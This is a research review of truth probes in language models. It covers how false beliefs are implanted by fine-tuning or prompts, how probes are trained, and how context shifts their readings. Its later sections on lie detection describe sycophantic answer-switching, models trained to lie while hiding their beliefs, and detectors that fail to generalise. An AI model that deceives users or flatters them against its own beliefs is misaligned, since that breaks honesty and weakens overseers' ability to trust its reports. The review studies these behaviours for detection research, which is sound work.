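| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often fragile | detected |

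The ordinary truth probe is more relevant to dialogue. Slocum and colleagues trained it on general knowledge, then tested it on a true and a false answer to each question about an implanted claim. For most claims, it scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Both answers appeared in the same position, and nobody in the conversation had vouched for the false one. This shows that a truth probe doesn't read only what speakers have vouched for.

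But the same probe gave these reversed verdicts when the claim appeared only in the system prompt. Those models often abandoned the claim under pressure, so a high score doesn't show that a belief is robust. The prompt may have briefly persuaded the model, or the model may have accepted the claim for the conversation without believing it. Acceptance would explain why belief in the claims fell sharply when the researchers told prompted models to answer according to what they actually believed, but a model that followed its latest instruction would have behaved the same way.

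Fine-tuning doesn't produce a perfect example of belief either. The documents are full of assertions, so a model might just learn what such texts usually claim. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the strict probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions, although the researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't imply disbelief.

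Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make prompted claims work more like implanted ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and stated each document's claim in a special section of the prompt. They then put new claims in that section and counted how often the model acted on a claim without citing the prompt. The rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

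The untrained model often went along with a claim too, but it almost always said where the claim came from, so it was closer to quoting the prompt than to asserting the claim. Training changed this, but the model still gave up new claims more readily than claims taught by fine-tuning when a user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words. In the untrained model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely for false claims as for true ones. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe, however, had scored most prompted falsehoods as true without any such training. The two experiments used different models, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that every internal readout measures the same belief.

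### Answers the model has not written yet

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives researchers another way to look for something the model hasn't written. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final multiple-choice answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partway through this text. They compared the probes with another language model that read the same text and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

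On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often identify the answer well before a reader could. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start. In 215 of 522 responses from this model, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and rose as the written reasoning progressed.

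These results depended on the kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which combine activations from many tokens using learned weights. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance. Truth probes usually read a single token, so they could miss an answer available elsewhere in the model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same kind of lead without relying on a probe. At each point before the answer, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or "no":

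δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.08 and "no" a probability of 0.01. Then δ = log(0.08/0.01) ≈ 2.1, and "yes" has 89% of the two answers' combined probability. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as settled once δ was at least 2 for "yes" or at most −2 for "no", provided the preference didn't switch again before the model answered. They call this commitment, but they mean a private preference, not publicly vouching for a claim.

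In one experiment, Qwen3-4B had to do simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and write several lines before giving its verdict. On average, the answer settled 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared. A linear readout of the activations could also recover δ, though a readout trained on some prompts worked much worse on others.

Both studies are evidence that a probe can read more than what someone has already said. They are weaker evidence that it can read a belief, because they detect the answer the model is going to give. When Qwen3-4B got a comparison of two sums wrong, its preference had usually settled on the wrong answer in advance, and Zhang and colleagues say that δ doesn't measure truth or belief in general. In a quiz where every answer has to be wrong, δ could settle on "Sydney" before the model wrote anything, even if the model believed that Australia's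 capital was Canberra.

An early answer may also have little effect on the final one. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ slightly by steering, but this didn't reliably change the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different decision, whether a model should call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the choice before the model started to write, sometimes before any of its reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This is good evidence that the models use what the probe detects, but the probe detects a plan of action rather than a belief about the world.

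### Does the belief belong to the model or to a character?

Even a state that passed all these tests might not be the model's own belief. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chat model is always playing a part. On their view, it is wrong to attribute beliefs to the dialogue agent itself, though a character can appear to have beliefs as long as the model plays it convincingly. Shanahan's later paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the start.

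Suppose a model can play an assistant who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or a pub-quiz bluffer who insists that the capital is Sydney. If the role-play view is right, a truth probe might read whatever the current character takes to be true. Its score could then change when the model switches characters, without any change in the model's own beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that we should doubt models have beliefs because all they do is predict text. They say this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because it helps. A model could likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* acknowledges that the distinction between acting and playing at acting becomes less clear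 once an agent can send real emails.

If belief is defined by its function, a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever role the model is playing. The model wouldn't need a human mind to have beliefs in this sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares beliefs in chat models to beliefs in animals. People accept that animals have beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are exactly like human ones.

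The functional reply is compatible with part of the role-play view. A state that guides the model only while it plays the bluffer functions as that character's belief. If another state still represents Canberra as the capital, and the model uses it to decide which answers the bluffer should get wrong, that state is a better candidate for the model's own belief. Researchers can look for such a state by giving a model different roles.

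### If a model can't assert anything

The conversational record raises a similar question, because commitments normally come from speech acts such as assertions. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models can't perform speech acts. He reasons that using language is a way of acting, and that acting requires intentions, which models lack because they are not autonomous organisms. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue instead that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position. They compare chatbots to children still learning to assert, and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which have some but not all of the features of assertion.

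If Gubelmann is right, a model never vouches for anything, and strictly speaking it can't lie. The user's commitments would be unaffected. The model could still represent what the assistant has claimed, much as a reader keeps track of the claims of a character in a novel, who has never asserted anything to anyone. A probe could therefore track the assistant's apparent commitments even if nobody really has them.

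The four criteria for belief don't depend on assertion either. An alarm for statements that contradict the model's beliefs would be just as useful whether or not those statements count as lies.

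## How are truth probes trained, and why does high accuracy leave the question open?

Researchers train most truth probes on short factual sentences, and the probes often classify new sentences of the same kind almost perfectly. That accuracy shows something in the activations separates true sentences from false ones, but it doesn't show what that something is, because in most of these datasets the true sentences are also the ones the model believes and would say.

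### Fitting a direction to labelled statements

Training starts with statements that a researcher has labelled as true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The researcher saves the model's activation h for each one and leaves the model itself unchanged. Logistic regression, a common method, then searches for the w and b in s = σ(w·h + b) that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

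In the first section's example, the true Canberra sentence scored 0.88, so its loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. The false Sydney sentence scored 0.18, so its loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the Canberra sentence had scored 0.18, its loss would have been 1.7. Confident mistakes have a high loss, so training adjusts w and b to avoid them.

Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can separate the statements correctly and still miss the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose a model adds 1 to the first entry of an activation when a statement about a city is true and subtracts 1 when it is false. The model also represents the size of the city, by adding 0.5 to both entries for a large city and subtracting 0.5 from both for a small one. Four statements then have these activations:

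- true, large city: (1.5, 0.5)
- true, small city: (0.5, −0.5)
- false, large city: (−0.5, 0.5)
- false, small city: (−1.5, −0.5)

Truth lies along the direction (1, 0), but logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the effect of size. Both true statements then score 1 and both false ones score −1 before the logistic function is applied.

Marks and Tegmark's alternative is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

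θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In the example, this gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points along the truth axis. Size cancels out because each group has one large city and one small one. If most of the true statements had been about large cities, the difference would have included size too.

Both directions classify all four statements correctly, so accuracy can't show which is better. Steering can sometimes reveal a difference. Marks and Tegmark trained both kinds of probe on statements about cities, then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations over false Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels the false translations true as confidently as it does correct ones. The difference of means reached 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. But a difference of means trained on likely and unlikely text containing no facts reached 0.70, even though it was a poor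 truth classifier. A strong steering effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth.

### Finding a direction without labels

Labels are only available where people already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search to avoid them. The method has three steps:

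1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and save the activation for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect which word the text ends with.
3. Find a w and b that turn the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", with the smallest average loss:

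L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, which keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0.25.

Scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever choice gave higher accuracy. The loss is also lower for extreme scores. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have a loss of 0.16 even if the model is that unsure, so the probe's scores are not the model's degrees of belief.

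The method was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. These were early models, and accuracy was 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one that generates text the way current chat models do.

The method's main weakness is that many features satisfy its loss. Suppose a speaker endorses one of the two answers before each question. A probe for "the answer the speaker gave" could then score 1 for that answer and 0 for the other, with zero loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. In a dialogue, the most prominent feature could easily be what someone said.

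### When the labels coincide

Labels don't remove this problem, because several features can match them equally well. Suppose an activation has three entries, each either +1 or −1. The first represents whether a statement is true, the second whether the model believes it, and the third whether the model would assert it in that conversation. (This is an idealisation, since a model has access to the truth only through what it has learned.) A probe could read any one of the three entries:

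| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for belief | Probe for assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital", said sincerely | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "Sydney is the capital", which the model would deny | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A falsehood that the model believes and repeats | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| "Sydney is the capital", said to mislead a tourist | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The usual training data contain only statements like those in the first two rows. All three probes classify these perfectly, and adding thousands more wouldn't distinguish the probes. Training on these rows with either logistic regression or the difference of means would weight the three entries equally, giving (1, 1, 1), which scores the lie in the last row as false. If the third entry were twice as large, the same training would produce a probe that scores the lie as true. How the probe scores a lie would therefore depend on how prominent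 each feature is in the model.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to using human labels to represent what a model knows. Anyone with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is. They add that a probe score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling the statements apart.

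Better data can remove some of these coincidences. Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so likelihood alone doesn't explain the truth probes' results. But the statements had no speakers, so they couldn't separate truth from what someone would assert.

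### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four criteria for belief, showed in 2023 that a probe can easily learn the wrong feature. They rebuilt an early method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On LLaMA 30B, the rebuilt probes did well on subjects missing from their training data. But when Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six probes did worse than chance. Accuracy stayed poor even after they added other negated statements to the training data. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search achieved a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the minimum because the method can always swap its two labels.

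Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the earlier probes had found features that only correlate with truth. One such feature may be how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe relying on association would classify "Paris is in France" as true, but it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Training on both statements and their negations removes the advantage of relying on association, and it improved Marks and Tegmark's probes on other negated sentences. Using a larger model also helped. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

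Negation matters in dialogue because people use it to disagree. If a user says that Sydney is the capital and the model replies, "Sydney is not the capital," a probe that reads association would give the claim and the denial similar scores.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe has to classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements whose truth a model could not have learned. They invented places, medicines and words, wrote sentences about them such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed these with true and false statements. On 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, standard two-class probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain.

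Their alternative, sAwMIL, uses three linear probes, one each for true, false and "neither" statements, to separate each class from the rest. It also learns which tokens to use instead of always reading the last one, since in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" there is nothing to evaluate before "Latvia". A calibration step, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The sAwMIL probes transferred between subjects better than the other probes did. Their directions for true and false were nearly independent, not opposites, averaging 1.93 on a measure that is 1 if both lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent. A low score on a truth probe may therefore mean that the model has no information about a statement, rather than that it represents the statement as false.

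In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of probe to measure how much its classifications depend on the labels. They trained it to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many classifications changed.

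| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |

The models did not change, so every flip came from the researchers' choice of which statements to label true. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar claims destabilise a model's representation of truth more than familiar fiction does. The results also have a simpler explanation. The invented statements' activations lay close to those of real factual statements, so relabelling them was bound to move the boundary, whereas fictional statements formed a separate cluster. That cluster may partly reflect a different writing style, although the fictional city statements were worded much like the real ones and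 still lay far from them.

Conversations contain many claims like the invented ones. When a user says "My sister's name is Ana," the model has no earlier knowledge to check the claim against, but a two-class probe will still score it.

### Why a model would learn a truth direction at all

The one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues offers an explanation for why truth directions exist. Its training sequences have four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "Australia's capital, Canberra, France's capital, Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With ρ = 0.8 and 20 possible attributes, a model that does not use the first pair can give the correct second attribute a probability of only 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. A model that distinguishes correct first pairs from random ones can raise this probability to 1 after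 a correct pair, and should lower it to 0.05 after a random one.

The model detects the difference by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. When they match, their contributions largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. When they don't match, the vector is longer and the prediction after rescaling is less confident. True and false sequences become linearly separable only after rescaling. In a version of the model with learned word vectors, memorisation took about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

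Real text has some of the same structure. In a set of news articles with labelled events, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.1% of the events mentioned with certainty were marked as not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. Llama 3 8B was also less likely to complete a fact correctly after false sentences.

This origin supports the expected-answer reading more than the others. The model learns the direction because information about a passage's reliability helps it predict the rest of the passage, a concrete case of Herrmann and Levinstein's point that tracking truth can help a system predict text. "True" here means only the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in the training data, so a common misconception would count as true. The mechanism doesn't track who made a claim, so it gives little support to the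 conversational-record reading. The belief reading remains possible, because the comparison depends on a memorised fact that the model keeps even when the text contradicts it. Ravfogel and colleagues present this mechanism as one possibility, probably not the only one, and large models may use their truth directions for other things.

### From factual errors to lies

If probes read truth in general, one trained on facts should also detect lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction, or as moral judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The direction isn't limited to facts about the real world, because this included fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"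 counts as true.

The same probes did little better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- **Sycophancy.** The model first answered a science question with no earlier conversation. It then saw the question again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. Ying and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.
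- **Inverted expectations.** A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement was then what the user expected, and a true one counted as the lie.

The second result, a score near 0.55, fits neither a probe that followed literal truth nor one that followed the user's expectation. Because the labels were reversed, a probe that followed literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectation close to 1.

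How to interpret the sycophancy result depends on whether the model was lying. An expert's opinion is evidence, and the model switched answers more often when it had been unsure of its first one, so its belief may sometimes have changed. In those cases, a belief probe should score the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but persuasion can also change a correct belief.

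Chat training seems to contribute to the gap. Probes trained on factual statements reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so a shared direction exists even though training on facts alone doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions that range from general to specific. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. A general direction may therefore be good for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

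Results were similar for lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset. Anthropic summarises them as a failure to generalise from one type of lie to another. One hypothesis it raises is that the detectors picked up the wrong features because they learned from lies the model hadn't produced itself.

### A lie detector needs two things to compare

A lie is an assertion that contradicts the speaker's belief, so a lie detector needs evidence of both the assertion and the belief. Even a perfect belief probe would give "Sydney is the capital" a low score when the model isn't lying, as in the wrong-answers quiz or a quotation from the user's uncle.

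Test data also need both a belief and an assertion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The usual answer serves as the belief and the reply as the assertion. This rules out most honest mistakes, but a model that follows an instruction to deceive may be playing a part the user asked for.

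Researchers can avoid that objection by training a model to lie without being told to, but they then have to check that it still believes the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), found that existing models of this kind often failed the check, which makes earlier results on them, good or bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. All four of their detectors, including two activation probes, worked better on prompted lies as models became more capable, but the probes did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning still achieved 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest replies. Cooney and colleagues say this was partly because they had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

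Even with both ingredients, a lie detector can catch only some kinds of deception. Anthropic notes that a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. The model that recommends a hotel near the Opera House without correcting the user's mistake about the capital may write only true sentences.

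## Does the readout depend on what the surrounding text says?

A truth probe's score for a sentence usually changes with the text before it, and irrelevant text can change the score as much as relevant text does. This happens outside dialogue too, for example when a statement about a picture follows a description of the picture. Such passages make it easier to study why the score changes, because they have no speakers who might lie, joke or disagree.

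### Why text could move the score

Suppose a news report says that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney, and the probe then scores the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The score could rise for any of these reasons:

- **Updating.** The model treats the report as evidence and changes its belief about the world. The change should be larger when the source is reliable and smaller when the model was already sure of the answer.
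- **A store of what the text says.** The model keeps track of the situation that the text describes, whether or not it believes the text.
- **Repetition.** The words "Sydney" and "capital" have just appeared, which makes the sentence easier to predict.

Repetition affects people too, making statements seem truer to them. Hasher and colleagues found this in 1977 when they had students rate statements in three sessions, with some statements appearing in all three. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth.

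| Text before the Sydney sentence | Updating | Store of the text | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source says Sydney is the capital | rises | rises | rises |
| A source that is usually wrong says so | hardly changes | rises | rises |
| A reliable source says Sydney isn't the capital | stays low | stays low | rises |
| Text about something else | no change | no change | no change |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the explanations make different predictions only when the source is unreliable or denies the claim, and that only these cases can establish what a probe measures.

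### Premises that support, contradict or have no bearing

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how a premise affects a probe's score for a later sentence, the hypothesis. Some of their test material describes a picture that the model can't see. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet." The rest consists of school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. For these, the premises are facts like "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and the hypothesis is one of the two answers.

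Each premise and hypothesis ends with a verdict, "is correct" or "is incorrect", and the probe reads the activation at the hypothesis's verdict. Schouten and colleagues scored every hypothesis with both verdicts and combined the results:

p = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

If the probe gives 0.8 with "correct" and 0.3 with "incorrect", the combined score is 0.75. The premise effect is the score after a premise marked correct, minus the score with no premise. It should be positive for a premise that supports the hypothesis and negative for one that contradicts it. An effect in the wrong direction counts as an error, and so do four kinds of inconsistency:

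- **E1:** random letters in place of the premise change the score.
- **E2:** an unrelated premise changes the score.
- **E3:** a premise marked incorrect moves the score in the same direction as it does when marked correct.
- **E4:** the score depends on whether the premise is marked correct or incorrect.

E3 is an error for a model that accepts what the text says, and E4 is an error for a model that relies on its own opinion of the premise, so no probe that responds to premises can avoid both. All four errors are expressed as multiples of the premise effect. Suppose a supporting premise raises the score from 0.50 to 0.80 when marked correct, and from 0.50 to 0.56 when marked incorrect. Then E3 is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, and E4 is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8.

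The table gives the results for logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B, each at its most accurate layer.

| Material | Probe's training data | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science questions | with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures | with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

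**Irrelevant text.** When probes were trained without premises, random letters moved the score about as far as a real premise did. None of the three explanations predicts this, because random letters provide no evidence, describe nothing and share no words with the hypothesis. The probe may be responding to the extra sentence or its verdict. Training with premises roughly halved the error, and this improvement came from the probe because the model was the same.

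Irrelevant text also affects what models write. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which an unrelated passage before a question led six models to disregard their learned answers in more than 60% of cases.

In the science questions, marking a premise incorrect removed most of its effect or reversed it. The wording was otherwise identical, so repeated topic words can't explain the difference. Repetition of the word "correct" alone doesn't explain it either, because it should have raised the scores of wrong answers when the premises were marked correct instead of incorrect. Their average score fell from 0.41 to 0.24.

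This result favors the view that the probe reads a store of what the text says. Llama 2 had probably learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere, yet the readout followed the text when the text marked this incorrect. The model may still have updated its belief, if it gave the text more weight than its own knowledge. Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of another model, OLMo 7B. The version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to the text's verdicts in its later layers, which suggests that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

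**Pictures.** A description marked incorrect moved the score in the same direction as one marked correct, and 79% as far. In the larger Llama 2 13B, the figure was 91%. The model had no other knowledge of the picture, so if the score reflected a record of what the text says, it should have depended on whether the description was marked correct. The result fits better with repetition or a looser association between words such as "water" and "wet". A reading more favorable to such a record is that a wrong description can be nearly right, since the picture might show five children in the water instead of four.

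Choosing another layer doesn't avoid the problem. Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama 2 7B where a probe classified hypotheses more accurately than chance without also responding to the premises.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues then kept the text fixed and changed the model's activations. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for premises marked correct towards the "false" end of the truth direction, by the distance between the average true and average false activation. Scores for the answers that the premises supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and scores for the answers they contradicted rose.

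Repetition can't explain this, because no word changed. The push on the premise didn't simply carry over to the hypothesis either, because both scores would then have fallen. The model seems to use a premise's position along the direction to work out what follows from it. But people draw inferences from suppositions as readily as from beliefs, so the position could represent either what the model believes or what the text says.

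### How context turns and stretches the truth vector

The truth direction itself may also differ between contexts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured this in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they wrote prompts that told the model to support or refute it, with and without a relevant passage. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counted as the true choice. They computed the truth vector v by subtracting the activation for the false choice from the activation for the true choice, both taken at the last token before the reply.

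They compared the vector with context, v_c, and the vector without it, v_n, using two measures:

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)]

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

The angle θ is 0° if both vectors point the same way and 90° if they are at right angles. A relative magnitude above 1 means context moves the two choices further apart. For example, if v_n = (2, 0) and v_c = (2, 2), the angle is 45° and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2.

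In early layers, the vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, and then stayed similar or grew again. The early angles may have little to do with truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, before the model has computed a general truth direction. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, relative magnitude ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets. Results were more mixed in the other models.

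Adarsh and colleagues replaced the relevant passage with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia text or a passage about another statement. In the two larger models, relevant passages usually changed the vector's direction more than irrelevant ones did, while in the two smaller models the difference was mainly in the vector's length. Dense legal passages often had no more effect than irrelevant text, perhaps because the models couldn't make much use of them.

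Passages that contradicted what a model had likely learned had the most consistent effect. In Llama, they turned the vector 13° to 22° further than irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with what the model had likely learned turned it between 10° less and 2° more than irrelevant text did. Both kinds of passage discuss the statement's topic, so repetition is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but either updating or a store of the text could explain it.

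Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both vectors but leave the angle and the relative magnitude unchanged. These measures therefore show how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, but not whether it makes the statement look more true. Adarsh and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the angle and the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False".

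### Does the model weigh the text as evidence?

The best evidence that models update on the surrounding text comes from their written answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the prompt attributes a false claim to a source and states how accurate that source has been in the past. Models followed the claim more often when the source had been more accurate, which we wouldn't expect if they were only repeating the claim or storing the text. But the experiment measured answers, and a truth probe might not show the same pattern.

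Reasonable updating should also depend on how sure the model was beforehand, but the evidence on this is less favorable. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that four of five models followed a contrary passage almost regardless of how certain they had been, at least 97% of the time when certainty was low and at least 94% of the time when it was high.

A model can also respond to how reliable a text has been so far. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the correct completion was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Steering activations towards "true" made it more probable again. The expected-answer reading would explain the drop, but a store of the two false claims wouldn't, because neither claim supplied the answer to the next sentence.

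Truth probes can be less sensitive to such errors. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples before each test question. Probes trained on isolated facts ranked correct answers above wrong ones about equally well whether three of the examples were wrong or all five were right. This is compatible with the previous result, because a run of errors could lower every score without changing the ranking.

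Bao and colleagues' probes also worked on summaries of news articles, where a "true" summary is one that matches the article. So a direction learned from facts about the world can help separate claims that a text supports from claims that it doesn't. This is consistent with the probes reading the model's record of what the text says, but a model that believed the articles would produce the same result.

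### Decoding the situation a text describes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked directly for a store. They drew on dynamic semantics, a family of linguistic theories in which each sentence updates an information state. Like Stalnaker's context set, an information state contains every situation that is still possible. A proposition is true if it holds in all those situations, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown.

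The researchers further trained two older models, BART and T5, on text from simple tasks. In one, a text adventure, a player who takes the only item in a chest, a key, leaves the chest empty, even if the text never says so. A linear probe labelled each proposition true, false or unknown. With T5, it got every proposition right in 53.8% of game states, compared with 9.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the start.

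Word repetition explains little of this. "You close the chest" makes "the chest is closed" true and "the chest is open" false, but it shares the key word only with the first. About half of the players' actions shared no words with any of the propositions.

Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations in a task about beakers of coloured liquid. In one text someone empties the first beaker, and in another someone empties the second. They copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. After the edit, 75% of T5's next instructions were compatible with both beakers being empty, compared with 38% before, so the model was using the stored situation. Since the beakers were invented and the text was the only evidence about them, the experiment can't distinguish a store of what the text says from updated beliefs.

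BART and T5, unlike current chat models, encode each token using the text both before and after it, so the activations for a beaker's first description can reflect a later instruction to empty it.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses this work alongside a newer method for decoding what is true in a small invented world. The newer method comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," it decodes LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from the activations in three steps:

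1. Separate probes check each token for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. They find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly the model links each country to each name. An activation has one part that represents the word and another, the binding part, that represents what the word goes with. The binding parts of "Alice" and "Laos" are similar, while those of "Alice" and "Peru" are not.
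3. The method assigns each country to the name with the highest similarity. If Laos scores 6 with Alice and 1 with Bob, the result is LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

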